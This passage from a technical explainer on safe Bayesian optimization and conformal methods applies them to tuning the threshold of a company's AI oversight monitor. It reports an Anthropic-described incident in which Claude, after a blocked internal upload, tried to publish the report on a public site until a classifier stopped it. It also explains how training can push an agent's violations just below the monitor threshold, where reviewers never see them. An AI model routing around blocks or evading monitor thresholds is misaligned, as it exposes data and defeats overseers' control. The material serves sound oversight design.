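Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt under conditions that met all its assumptions. They used 100 random functions drawn from a known Gaussian process, with 100 starting points for each. SafeOpt very rarely tried a setting whose value fell below the safety limit, while an ordinary optimizer that ignored the limit did so regularly.

SafeOpt was then tested on a public set of film ratings, with 1,682 films and 943 users. Each algorithm had to find films that a user would love without ever recommending one that the user would rate below the average of all ratings. For one user, all the algorithms started from *Return of the Jedi*. SafeOpt's next four suggestions, among them *The Empire Strikes Back* and *Stargate*, all scored above that average. The ordinary optimizer's fourth suggestion, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, scored below it. Across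 all users, SafeOpt did make unsafe recommendations, but very rarely.

The third test used recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries. Electrodes on the spine can help them recover movement, but a bad configuration is often painful and sets back their rehabilitation. Sui and colleagues fitted a kernel to data from 351 stimulations with 126 configurations, then ran the algorithms to search for the configuration that produced the most muscle activity. SafeOpt explored a large part of the safely reachable set, with very few violations. In both the film and the rat tests, the researchers could look up the result of a bad choice in existing data instead of trying it on a person or an animal.

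Unlike the other tests, the quadrotor tests carried a risk that a bad setting would wreck the machine. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) had already used SafeOpt to tune a flight controller, with a minimum level of performance as the only safety limit. Berkenkamp and colleagues repeated this kind of test and then added other safety limits. They flew a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 and tracked its position with overhead cameras. A laptop chose each new setting in less than a second, so the flights could continue without human help.

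In the linear-control test, the quadrotor had to move one meter, and the researchers scored its flight over five seconds. The algorithm tuned two parameters, each between −0.6 and 0.1. A setting counted as unsafe if the quadrotor flew significantly worse than with the starting controller. The researchers fixed the length-scale at 0.05, a fourteenth of the range, and set b = 2. The algorithm kept its first three trials close to the starting setting, then spread out to enlarge the safe set, and finally concentrated on the most promising region. None of its 30 evaluations was unsafe, and it turned a sluggish controller into a fast and smooth one.

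Thirty evaluations are too few to show that violations are rare. By the rule for clean records, 30 trials without a violation show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 10% of such trials are unsafe, and this assumes the trials are independent. The result does show that a cautious search can cover a useful range in a few dozen trials, even on a machine with a proprietary onboard controller whose exact behavior nobody had modeled.

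The next test tuned a nonlinear controller to reduce the quadrotor's average distance from its target position. The researchers again defined safety as acceptable performance, and the algorithm moved toward very aggressive controllers, which did well on that measure but amplified measurement noise. The researchers ended the experiment after the first serious crash. They then added a safety limit of 0.5 radians per second on the quadrotor's rotation speed, because rapid rotation is a sign of dangerous oscillation. With that limit, the algorithm stopped expanding the set of allowed settings before it broke any limit, and it improved the flight by increasing the damping instead.

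Even if the theorem's assumptions hold, its guarantee covers only what g measures. The first version of the nonlinear test measured how closely the quadrotor followed its target, and a controller can follow it closely until it loses control. The company with the monitor would make the same mistake if its planted cases left out a kind of violation that reviewers often miss.

In the last tests, the quadrotor flew circles with a radius of one meter. Its root-mean-square distance from the planned path could not exceed 20 centimeters, and the rotation limit still applied. The algorithm tuned the controller at one meter per second, then used a kernel over speeds to apply the results to faster flights. It raised the speed to 1.8 meters per second without breaking either limit. The aggressive controllers that were best at low speed became unsafe at higher speeds, where the best settings were gentler.

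### Variants for several thresholds

When there is only one threshold and usefulness always rises with it, most safe search methods would behave similarly and run the loosest allowed setting. They differ more when a company tunes several thresholds, such as separate ones for file transfers, messages and programs, because the edge of the safe set is then a surface with many points to explore.

SafeOpt can have trouble when safety and usefulness have different units. It runs the marked setting with the widest interval, but an interval of 60 reviewer hours can't be meaningfully compared with one of 3 percentage points. If the algorithm compares the bare numbers, it will keep choosing settings that reduce uncertainty about reviewer hours. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data or the uncertainties. StageOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2018, avoids the comparison. It first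 measures only safety, expanding the safe set until its measurements are accurate enough or a set number of rounds has passed. It then runs an ordinary optimizer inside that set.

This separation also helps when the two measurements require different work. In a medical trial, doctors can use the first stage to ask patients only whether a treatment is comfortable. Sui and colleagues used StageOpt to choose spinal cord stimulation for patients with spinal injuries. They report that it explored a larger safe region and found better stimulation than expert physicians did. The company can count reviewer hours from its logs with almost no effort, so nearly all of its trials would be in the first stage.

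Both SafeOpt and StageOpt can waste trials on safe settings that nobody wants to use. Suppose the company could save a lot of time by loosening the threshold for messages, but almost none by loosening the one for file transfers. StageOpt would still map the edge of the safe set for both thresholds, at six weeks per measurement. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) illustrates this with a simulated problem in which StageOpt kept testing settings near the limit even though the best setting was already known to be safe.

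Their own method, GoOSE, learns about safety only where it matters for the goal. An ordinary optimizer, which need not take any precautions, proposes a setting. GoOSE then does one of three things:

- If the lower bounds show that the proposal is safe, it runs the proposal.
- If the proposal might be safe but the evidence is insufficient, it measures other settings, already known to be safe, that can help decide the question.
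- If even the upper bounds, less a tolerance ε, cannot establish that the proposal is safe, it removes the proposal and asks the optimizer for another.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, GoOSE takes only safe actions, and in their experiments it needed significantly fewer measurements than earlier methods. In the worst case it saves no measurements, because the optimizer may propose settings in every direction. GoOSE also depends on a sensible optimizer. If the optimizer overestimates the time a loose file-transfer threshold would save, GoOSE will spend weeks checking whether that threshold is safe.

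The number of possible settings is a separate problem, because SafeOpt's theorem assumes a finite list and the algorithm has to check every setting on it. Three thresholds with 100 values each give a million combinations, and six give a trillion. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) works on a continuous range instead. Like the later method by Bottero and colleagues, it runs the most informative safe setting and needs no separate Lipschitz constant. It still assumes smoothness, because it needs a kernel and a length-scale.

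Newer methods often keep SafeOpt's structure and change one part. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) keeps the safe set, the settings that might be best and the settings that could enlarge the safe set, but computes the confidence bounds differently. Its theorem guarantees safety for each round separately, so the risk can add up over a long search.

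### Use in industry and medicine

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, that used Bayesian optimization to tune real machines. Only 16 used safe exploration. Fifty-seven used the basic method without extensions, and ten allowed the search to break unknown limits as long as the final setting respected them.

Of the 16 safe studies, six used laboratory demonstrators such as quadrotors and pendulums, and five came from industry. The industrial studies tuned a free-electron laser, an electric motor, current and voltage control, and two high-precision motion systems. A violation there can damage expensive equipment, which gives the operator a good reason to accept a slower search. None of the review's 17 medical studies, which include work on exoskeletons and artificial limbs, is in the safe group. The review's 110 studies do not include StageOpt's trial with spinal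 patients.

Medicine needs such methods. According to *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, slightly too much current in the wrong part of the brain is enough to start a seizure, and the dangerous settings differ from patient to patient. In the paper's simulations, standard Bayesian optimization performed poorly when a treatment's effect was small compared with the noise, because it spent too many trials at the edges of the permitted range, where the model was most uncertain. Most treatments in neurology and psychiatry have effects that small. A company that compares miss rates of 3.5% and 4% has a similar problem, and it also cannot run many trials.

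The largest practical difference between tuning a quadrotor and tuning an oversight threshold is how long each measurement takes. Thirty scored flights of five seconds each take two and a half minutes, and each starts under nearly the same conditions. Thirty measurements of six weeks each take about three and a half years, during which the company will replace its agent several times. Stenger and colleagues write that Bayesian optimization is still mostly limited to highly repetitive tasks with separate trials, and they call for research on less repetitive, more dynamic tasks.

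The review also identifies choosing the assumptions as an unsolved problem. In ordinary Bayesian optimization, researchers usually re-estimate the length-scale as data come in. Many safe methods keep it fixed, because a length-scale fitted to a few reassuring measurements can make the bounds too narrow. Researchers must then choose both it and b before the first trial. Berkenkamp and colleagues relied on their knowledge of how quadrotors fly, and described some of their choices as conservative in hindsight. Stenger and colleagues write that it is not always clear how to choose these numbers when the function is truly unknown, and would like to see it done in advance for an application outside the laboratory.

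## When the confidence bounds are wrong

After its first measurement, the company with the monitor could not run θ = 0.15, because with b = 2 the lower bound there was −0.33 points. With b = 1.8, the same data would have given a lower bound of 0.07 points, and the company could have run that threshold.

SafeOpt's safety proof holds only if b is large enough to keep the true margin inside every confidence interval. If b is too small, the true margin can lie below the lower bound. Because SafeOpt has no second safeguard, it may then run an unsafe setting while following its own rules.

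The developer can't find the right b by trial and error. If they start at b = 2 and raise it whenever a setting turns out to be unsafe, they make each correction only after trying an unsafe setting, which b was supposed to prevent. Starting at b = 6 and lowering it doesn't help, because only an unsafe setting would show that b had become too low. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a strict safety requirement rules out a tuning phase. Yet every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of replaced the theoretical b with a rule of thumb, such as a constant 2, 3 or 4. The quadrotor flights used 2. Stenger and colleagues found that 2 and 3 are still the usual choices, and cite a 2019 study by Wischnewski and others that reported safety violations caused by wrong Gaussian process parameters.

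### A valid scaling factor

The b in Berkenkamp and colleagues' theorem depends on γ, the most that the measurements could have revealed, which is hard to compute and makes the bounds wide. Fiedler and colleagues instead use a formula that follows from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis and needs only the settings actually measured. If the model has the right noise level σ, it is

b = B + √( ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

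Here K is the table of kernel values between the measured settings, det is the determinant, δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and B is an upper limit on the RKHS norm of g.

The company can easily compute the square root. After one measurement, K is 9 and σ² is 0.25, so the determinant is 37. With δ = 1%, the square root is about 3.6, which exceeds the usual b of 2 even before the company adds B.

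To define the *RKHS norm*, write g as a weighted sum of kernel bumps centered at settings θ₁ to θₘ:

g(θ) = a₁k(θ, θ₁) + … + aₘk(θ, θₘ).

The norm is then

‖g‖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(θᵢ, θⱼ) ).

The norm of a function that needs infinitely many bumps is defined as a limit. A single bump at θ = 0 with a height of 5 points has a weight of 5/9, so its norm is √((5/9)² × 9), or about 1.7, which is the company's minimum. Even with B at this minimum, b is about 5.3, and the loosest setting the company may run after its first measurement falls from 0.14 to about 0.05.

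### Ten thousand runs per function

Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong b on artificial functions with known values. They generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with an RKHS norm of 10, and first tested the confidence bounds without any search. For each function, they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each set, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the estimate everywhere. On average, the function went outside these bounds in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the bounds were reliable for some functions and nearly useless for others.

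A function can leave the bounds without causing an unsafe trial, so the researchers also ran SafeOpt itself. They set the safety limit slightly below each function's average value, which made part of the range unsafe. They gave the algorithm a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest true slope. On one function, SafeOpt with b = 2 broke the limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. With the valid b, the true norm and δ = 1%, it never broke the limit. When they set the norm too low, at 2.5, it broke the limit in 1,338 runs, although about 100 would be the most expected at the nominal 1% risk.

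That function was the worst of the 100. The table gives the results for all of them. LoSBO, in the last row, bases safety on a Lipschitz constant rather than b. Performance is how far the final recommendation lies above the safety limit, as a share of the best possible.

| Method | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, b = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
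| SafeOpt, valid formula, norm given as 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, valid formula, true norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, valid formula, norm given as 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The theorem guarantees at most 1% for each function, not just on average. With the understated norm, the average is 0.86%, but some functions exceed 1%, and a developer's only safety function may be one of them.

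Artificial functions can't show how often b = 2 fails on real machines, where many engineers have used it successfully. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge those successes and conclude that a fixed b produces cautious behavior but does not guarantee safety.

Even with the right norm, SafeOpt can break the safety limit if the kernel is wrong. In another test, the researchers gave it a length-scale four times too long, and roughly one run in ten broke the limit. Liu (2023), in *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits*, proved that even without a safety limit, no algorithm can achieve the lowest possible regret for two kernels of different smoothness at once.

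### Why nobody can supply the norm

The valid formula is safe only if B is at least as large as the true norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that can be used to derive such a B from ordinary engineering knowledge.

For any kernel, the norm of g can be approximated by the smallest norm possible for a function that matches g at a finite set of settings. This approximation gets closer as settings are added, but it never exceeds the true norm. Calculating it also requires exact values of g, and the developer has only noisy ones.

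For many common kernels, the norm also measures a kind of energy, with rapid wiggles counting for much more than slow ones. To calculate the norm this way, the company would have to know how much of its miss-rate curve consists of wiggles of each width, at thresholds it has never run. In a third description, the norm comes from writing g as a series and adding up its squared coefficients with different weights, but nobody knows those coefficients either.

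The norm has little to do with anything an engineer would recognize. The company's curve, a single bump, has a norm of 1.7 with a length-scale of 0.2. With a length-scale of 0.4, the same curve has no finite norm, so every B would be wrong. Yet the longer length-scale doubled the company's first step.

Most other uses of kernels avoid this difficulty because their theory requires only that the norm be finite, but safe search requires its value. Researchers still often assume that this value is available, as in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025).

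### Why a very large guess stalls the search

A developer who can't calculate B might choose a huge value to be safe. Suppose the company considers only multiples of 0.05 and measures the margin at θ = 0 perfectly. Even then, the standard deviation at θ = 0.05 is 0.74 points, and the estimate there is 4.85. Since b is at least as large as B, any B above about 6.6 puts the lower bound below zero, and the company never leaves θ = 0, however many planted cases it runs.

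A valid B could easily be larger than that. Under this kernel, the absolute value of g is at most 3 points times its norm, so the margin of about −95 points near θ = 1 requires a norm of at least 32. If the company leaves those settings in its model, any valid B prevents the search from starting.

The same thing happened in experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, where doubling the norm from 10 to 20 raised the share of runs that never started from 30% to 68%. They add that nobody can say what a "very conservative" norm would be, because people have no sense of how large the norm is in a given problem.

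### Safety from a Lipschitz constant alone

Fiedler and colleagues' own answer is *LoSBO*, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization. It uses the step rule from the company's Lipschitz walk to decide what is safe, and a Gaussian process only to choose among the safe settings. The proof that each step is safe takes one line. If the measured margin at θ′ is y = g(θ′) + e, with an error e no larger than E, then

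g(θ) ≥ g(θ′) − L × |θ − θ′| = y − e − L × |θ − θ′| ≥ y − E − L × |θ − θ′|,

and the rule allows θ only if the last expression is at least zero. The scaling factor b does not appear in the proof, so the developer can change it in the middle of a search, and a badly chosen kernel makes the search slower but not unsafe.

LoSBO was certain to have no violations in the table, because the researchers calculated L from the true functions and used noise with a known limit. The experiment tested how well LoSBO searches, and it did better than SafeOpt with the valid formula. However, there is no proof that LoSBO will find a good setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, though they never saw this happen.

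They also suggest doubling E to avoid false alarms. Suppose the company's measurements are never off by more than one point. With E = 1, LoSBO may run a setting with a true miss rate of 5%. That setting is safe, but a measurement could show 6% and cause an emergency stop. With E = 2, every setting it runs, apart from the seed, has a true miss rate of at most 4%, so measurements of those settings can't exceed 5%.

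The error in a miss rate measured on planted cases has no useful hard limit. In the company's walk, the chance that at least one of the six measurements understates the rate by more than a percentage point is about 7%. LoSBO's guarantee then also holds only with some probability, though the company can calculate that probability and improve it.

LoSBO still needs L. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers can derive L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, but must judge case by case whether it is reliable. Stenger and colleagues call finding such a limit "not trivial" and suggest simulation or a sensitivity analysis, which examines how strongly the output responds to the input.

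### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers keep the norm and try to estimate it. The most accurate method so far is in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026). It fits the simplest possible curve through a grid of points, computes that curve's norm, and repeats this on increasingly dense grids. The norms rise toward the true norm at a rate the theory predicts, so the method can extrapolate to an upper limit. For one wave-shaped test function, it estimated a limit of 21.29, and the true norm was 21.19.

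The method needs noise-free values on a dense grid over the whole range, up to 513 points in their one-variable tests, and every point must be safe to query. Wenzel and colleagues had in mind tasks such as replacing a slow control program with a fast approximation, where an engineer can query the slow program on a computer as often as needed. The company can query its monitor just as freely by replaying planted violations, but that measures the monitor's miss rate directly, so no norm is needed. The company still doesn't know how reviewers will behave, and it can't learn that from replays.

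Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm during the search from a few noisy measurements. In each round, their algorithm

1. generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, up to noise;
2. computes the norm of each;
3. takes as B a norm that is larger than all but the highest few, which with their numbers means leaving out just under 80.

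In a test on 200 functions, the method underestimated the norm in only two. On one function with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt ran unsafe settings with B = 1. With B = 25, it had not found the best setting by the end of the run. The new algorithm found the best setting without running an unsafe one. It also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials, none of them unsafe. With the values used in these tests, the theorem guarantees a safe search with a probability of about 89%, which is low if an unsafe setting can cause serious harm.

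The theorem also assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior on the unknown function. Instead of guessing the norm, the developer has to trust the procedure that generates the random functions.

### Safe data come from the flat part

Estimating the norm during the search has the same problem as estimating L during the search. The measurements have to come from safe settings, which tend to be where the function is smoothest. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a machine whose distance from its resting position is multiplied by a number a at every step. With a = 0.9999 it slowly settles down, and with a = 1.0001 it drifts away exponentially. An engineer who tested only values below 1 would not see the steep change just above 1.

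The company's miss-rate curve is likewise flat at strict thresholds and steep at looser ones. More data would not necessarily help. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) describes a standard estimate of the Lipschitz constant that approaches the true value as data accumulate, but in a safe search the measurements needed to correct the estimate may be at settings the developer must not run.

Tokmak and colleagues reply that only the smoothness near the explored region matters, so they estimate separate norms for small regions around the measurements. This keeps an abrupt change far from the measurements from stalling the search. But the setting the developer wants to try next always lies at the edge of the data or beyond it, and if the curve bends there, a local estimate misses the bend too.

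### Priors from related tasks and sampled functions

The missing information has to come from outside the search, and other searches are one source. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, fit a Gaussian process prior to data from similar systems, such as the same robot under different conditions. They choose the kernel's parameters based on calibration (whether the confidence intervals contain the true values as often as they should) and sharpness (how narrow the intervals are). Where data are scarce, the learned prior falls back on an ordinary kernel. On benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system, the learned priors made safe search considerably faster without compromising safety.

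The method assumes that the earlier systems are representative of the new one, for example because all were drawn independently from the same random process. Data from ten similar robots are of little use for predicting how an eleventh with a cracked joint will behave.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, from April 2026, lets the developer use any recipe for random functions as the prior, not only a Gaussian process. The algorithm generates many of these functions, adjusts each to fit the measurements, and uses the lowest and highest values at each setting as the confidence bounds. In one example with 1,000 settings and a 10% risk, the standard theory required 21,338 functions, while a refined version that counts how many functions touch the bounds ended with 674.

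This approach can handle jumps. If the company knows that its monitor gives some uploads a fixed score of 0.30, it can generate functions that drop sharply there. The researchers ran 20 trials on a real pendulum, and none was unsafe. But the guarantee holds only if the true function comes from the developer's recipe for generating functions, and the researchers leave the effect of a wrong recipe to future work. If the company didn't know about the uploads, none of its 674 functions would jump at 0.30, and the bounds would be narrow and wrong.

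### A limit from the records of earlier models

A developer of AI oversight could defend a limit on the miss rate's slope, over a stated range of thresholds, much more easily than a limit on the miss rate's norm. Suppose the developer wants to raise the threshold θ from 0.35 to 0.40. Violations that score between the two values will no longer reach a reviewer, and reviewers may also approve more of the violations they still see.

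The company can estimate the first effect from its records. Say it has kept 3,000 test violations from each of nine earlier versions of its agent. The monitor can score them all again without changing the live threshold. Depending on the version, 0.3% to 0.8% of them score between 0.35 and 0.40. The highest figure corresponds to a slope of 0.16, so the company sets L = 0.2 to leave a margin. For the second effect, it has to argue that reviewers won't become more careless when they get fewer alerts, and it can cite what happened when it changed θ before. An outside auditor could check each of these claims, but nobody could check that the norm of g is below 5.

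Nine versions are still weak evidence about a tenth. If each of the ten is equally likely to have the steepest curve, there is a 10% chance that the new one is steeper than any on record. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 99 earlier versions. The gap between 0.16 and 0.2 helps, but nine versions are too few to estimate how much.

The company could also test a learned prior by fitting it to eight versions, checking whether its bounds hold for the ninth, and repeating this for each version. If the bounds held all nine times and the checks were independent, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that the bounds fail for fewer than about 28% of versions. But the checks are not independent, because successive versions often share most of their training. Nine versions built on two base models may provide little more evidence than two versions would, and they reveal the least about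 the first version built on a third base model.

The record can also be misleading because of how the company collected it. If it used violations that reviewers caught in live traffic at θ = 0.35, the list would contain none with a lower score, because nobody reviewed those actions, and the curve would look flat below 0.35. Test violations avoid that gap, but they include only the kinds someone thought of. Updating the monitor is a smaller problem if the company kept the violations themselves and not just their scores, because the new monitor can rescore them.

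Training can make the record misleading at the threshold the company wants to try. Suppose the company penalizes the agent during training for actions that score θ or more. The remaining violations will tend to score just below θ. Nine versions trained with thresholds of 0.35 or less would have few violations between 0.35 and 0.40, so the record would support raising the threshold to 0.40. But the first version trained with θ = 0.40 could have a large share of its violations in that interval, where no reviewer would see them.

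## Learning from failures staged where they do no harm

The company can sometimes work out the miss rate at every θ without trying any of those settings on live traffic, in which case it doesn't need to search. It can do this with *staged failures*, which a developer produces on purpose in a test environment, where they do no harm. In a staged version of the theft, the agent succeeds, but the records are made up and the outside server belongs to the testers. Unlike planted test cases in live traffic, staged failures let the developer try even the worst settings.

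### Replaying a log

Suppose the monitor acts alone and blocks every action that scores θ or more. The company has logged the scores of 10,000 ordinary actions from last week and of 1,000 staged violations. From these logs it can work out what any θ would do by counting the ordinary actions that score at least θ, which the monitor would block needlessly, and the staged violations that score less, which it would let through. If 1,200 ordinary actions score at least 0.35 and 700 score at least 0.45, raising θ from 0.35 to 0.45 avoids 500 needless blocks a week.

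This works because an action's score does not depend on the threshold. A developer can also test a new classifier on live traffic by having it score every request but block none, while the old safeguard stays on. The trial shows how often the new classifier would raise false alarms, and users notice no difference.

### Where replay breaks down

Replay gives wrong answers when people or agents behave differently under a different threshold.

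At θ = 0.35, reviewers get 1,200 alerts a week, which take 100 hours to review at five minutes each. At θ = 0.20, they might get 3,000 alerts and miss violations that they now catch. Replaying the old verdicts would count those violations as caught, making the stricter setting look safer than it is.

Users who rephrase a refused request cause a similar error. Suppose a refusal classifier stops 90% of harmful requests, so the estimate from replay is that 10% get through. If every refused user tries up to two more times, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of users eventually get an answer. A log from a looser setting would contain few of these retries, because more users got an answer the first time.

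Agents also change course after an intervention. Anthropic explains that when the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. Usually it does, but the new path can also be worse. Anthropic describes a session inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, until the classifier stopped it. A log of sessions in which the first upload succeeded would not contain the second attempt, but a stricter threshold that blocked the upload might lead to it.

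Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Skip*, prove a general version of this point. They study teams of language models in which one model checks the others' work, and ask when the team can skip the check. If the check always ran, no one can tell from the log whether skipping it is always harmless or ruins some of the answers. Their remedy is to run each task once in full and once with each component left out, then compare the results. For a company, the equivalent is to let the agent repeat the same task in a test environment under different thresholds.

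A developer can correct a log for changed behavior if they know how likely the old and new agents are to take each action. They weight each logged case by the new agent's probability of taking the logged action divided by the old agent's. Suppose the old agent deleted files in 100 of 10,000 tasks, and did harm in ten of those and in 20 of the other 9,900. If the new agent would delete files in 4% of tasks instead of 1%, each of the ten harmful deletions counts four times and each of the 20 other harms counts 0.96/0.99 times. The forecast is then about 59 harms per 10,000 tasks, up from 30.

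*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a control method. The method caps the ratio at a number β, so the new agent can never take an action more than β times as often as the old one did. It uses data from the old agent to choose the largest β that keeps the risk within the tolerated level. The new agent cannot take an action the old agent never took, because there are no data to reweight. The method assumes the environment stays the same and only the agent's choices change. A company can compute the probabilities of actions for a language model it runs itself, but not for its reviewers or users.

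### Testing many thresholds at once

Once the company has staged failures that it trusts, it can compute the miss rate at each candidate θ, add an allowance for chance, and keep the loosest θ that passes. The allowance has to cover the bias from choosing among candidates as well as the error in measuring each one. As Prinster and colleagues point out, picking the loosest candidate that still looks safe favors candidates whose risk happens to be underestimated.

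Suppose the company compares 20 versions of its monitor, each on its own 1,000 staged violations. A version passes if it misses at most 38, a cutoff chosen so that a version with a true miss rate of 5% has at most a 5% chance of passing. If all 20 versions have true miss rates just over 5%, each has about a 4% chance of passing. There is then about a 59% chance that at least one passes by luck and the company adopts an unsafe version.

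Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a set of hypothesis tests:

1. The developer lists the candidate settings before looking at the data.
2. For each candidate, they start from the hypothesis that it is unsafe and compute a *p-value*, which here is the probability of seeing so few misses if the true miss rate were exactly at the limit.
3. They keep the candidates whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of tests.

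With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate they keep is safe. They can then pick any of these, such as the one that saves the most reviewer time, and the guarantee holds even if they choose it using the same data.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of candidates. With δ = 5% and 20 candidates, each p-value must be at most 0.25%, which allows only 31 misses in 1,000. *Fixed-sequence testing* avoids this stricter cutoff. The developer orders the candidates in advance, usually from strict to loose, tests each at the full 5%, and stops at the first one that fails. An unsafe setting can be accepted only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

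The table shows both corrections for a company that tests 20 thresholds on 1,000 staged violations and tolerates a miss rate of 5%. The upper limit is the highest true miss rate that the test cannot rule out.

| θ | Misses | Upper limit, fixed sequence | Upper limit, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 0.35 | 25 | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| 0.40 | 32 | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| 0.45 | 38 | 4.95% | 5.8% |
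| 0.50 | 46 | 5.8% | 6.8% |

Fixed-sequence testing allows θ = 0.45, while Bonferroni allows only 0.35. For one monitor and one set of cases, a looser threshold can only add misses, so once a threshold fails, every looser one fails too. The company can therefore take the loosest threshold that passes the uncorrected test, because fixed-sequence testing would give the same answer. It needs a correction for multiple testing when it compares different monitors or stages new cases for each threshold. If it tunes several thresholds together, there may be no obvious order from strict to loose. In that case, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest learning an order from a separate part of the data.

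Staging more violations also helps and endangers no one. With 10,000 of them, a single threshold could pass with a measured miss rate of 4.6% instead of 3.8%.

### Conformal risk control

Some of the same researchers later proposed a method with a weaker guarantee and a simpler calculation. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit the average risk. For the company, their rule is to choose the loosest θ at which

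(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 5%,

where n is the number of staged violations. With n = 1,000, this allows 49 misses.

The reasoning behind the rule puts the 1,000 staged violations and the next real one in a single list. If a threshold lets through at most 5% of the 1,001, and the real violation is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, its chance of getting through is at most 5%. The company doesn't know the real violation's score, so it counts that violation as a miss, which is why the rule adds 1. This can only make the threshold stricter.

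The 5% is an average over all possible outcomes, including which violations the company happened to stage. If the monitor acts alone and its scores rarely tie, a company that repeated the procedure with fresh cases would get an unsafe threshold about 48% of the time. In 90% of repetitions, the true miss rate would be between 3.9% and 6.2%.

The researchers' experiments show the same pattern. They tuned a program that marks growths in gut images so that it would miss at most 10% of the relevant area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits exceeded 10%. This is acceptable if a developer recalibrates often and cares about the total number of misses. If every setting in use has to be safe, Learn then Test is the better choice.

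Conformal risk control also requires that more caution never leads to a worse result. Without this condition, the risk can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. Overloaded reviewers break this condition, since they may approve at θ = 0 a violation they would have stopped at θ = 0.35. One fix is to score each case by its worst result at the chosen threshold or any stricter one. However, if reviewers miss 6% at θ = 0, this fix rules out every threshold.

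Two papers from 2026 weaken the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives guarantees that also cover several parameters at once. Prinster and colleagues start at the safe end and move toward riskier settings only while every setting so far has passed. Their proof requires that the losses change smoothly and that replacing one case would not change the chosen setting much. To use this method, the company would have to start from a setting where its reviewers can keep up.

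### Safety Sentry

Some recent systems choose their thresholds entirely in test environments. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small language model to review each action an agent proposes and decide whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. They had an agent carry out tasks without safety checks in nine real business applications, including a password manager and a medical records system. The applications ran on the researchers' own machines with invented data, so the agent's mistakes had real effects on the software but hurt nobody. Two language models labeled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements. Including cases adapted from five public test sets, they had 9,203 labeled steps and used 7,767 for training and the rest for testing.

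A single threshold τ separates executing from asking. If refusal is the model's most likely answer, the action stops there. Otherwise the system computes

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and executes the action if q is at least τ. A higher τ is therefore stricter, unlike the company's θ. For each service, the researchers looked for the τ with the lowest sum of two error rates: how often the system asks when it should execute, and how often it executes when it should ask. They found 0.78 for the password manager, 0.50 for a database service and 0.38 for a ticketing service. An action with q = 0.6 would go ahead in the database but need the user's approval in the password manager.

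Across all services, the best value was 0.68, with 5.05% needless questions and 4.96% missed ones. Chen and colleagues had found this value on the test data, so they chose again using separate data and got 0.65, with nearly the same error rates.

Adding the two rates treats a needless question as being as bad as a risky action that goes ahead without one. Few companies would accept that for a password manager. The sum also doesn't account for chance. The test set had about 488 steps that called for a question, so a miss rate of 4.96% has a 95% upper confidence bound of about 6.8%. That is above the company's 5% limit, so this threshold would fail.

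The researchers kept one service, an email system, out of training. On that service, 16.5% of the steps that should have gone ahead led to a needless question, and 7.7% of those that needed a question went ahead without one. The email data contained only 198 steps. Three mistakes in 39 steps would give that 7.7%, with an upper limit of about 19% on the true rate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a new deployment may need "some trial and tuning" of τ, which for a dangerous service would again mean risking the failures that the threshold is meant to prevent.

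### Learning when to skip a check

The method of Xu and colleagues, from September 2026, does include a confidence limit. It estimates how likely it is that skipping a check would leave the result at least as good, and skips the check if that probability exceeds a threshold. A threshold qualifies only if all of the following hold on the calibration tasks:

- No skip made a result worse.
- An 80% upper confidence limit on the rate of worse results is at most 15%.
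- The average result is at least as good as with every check in place.

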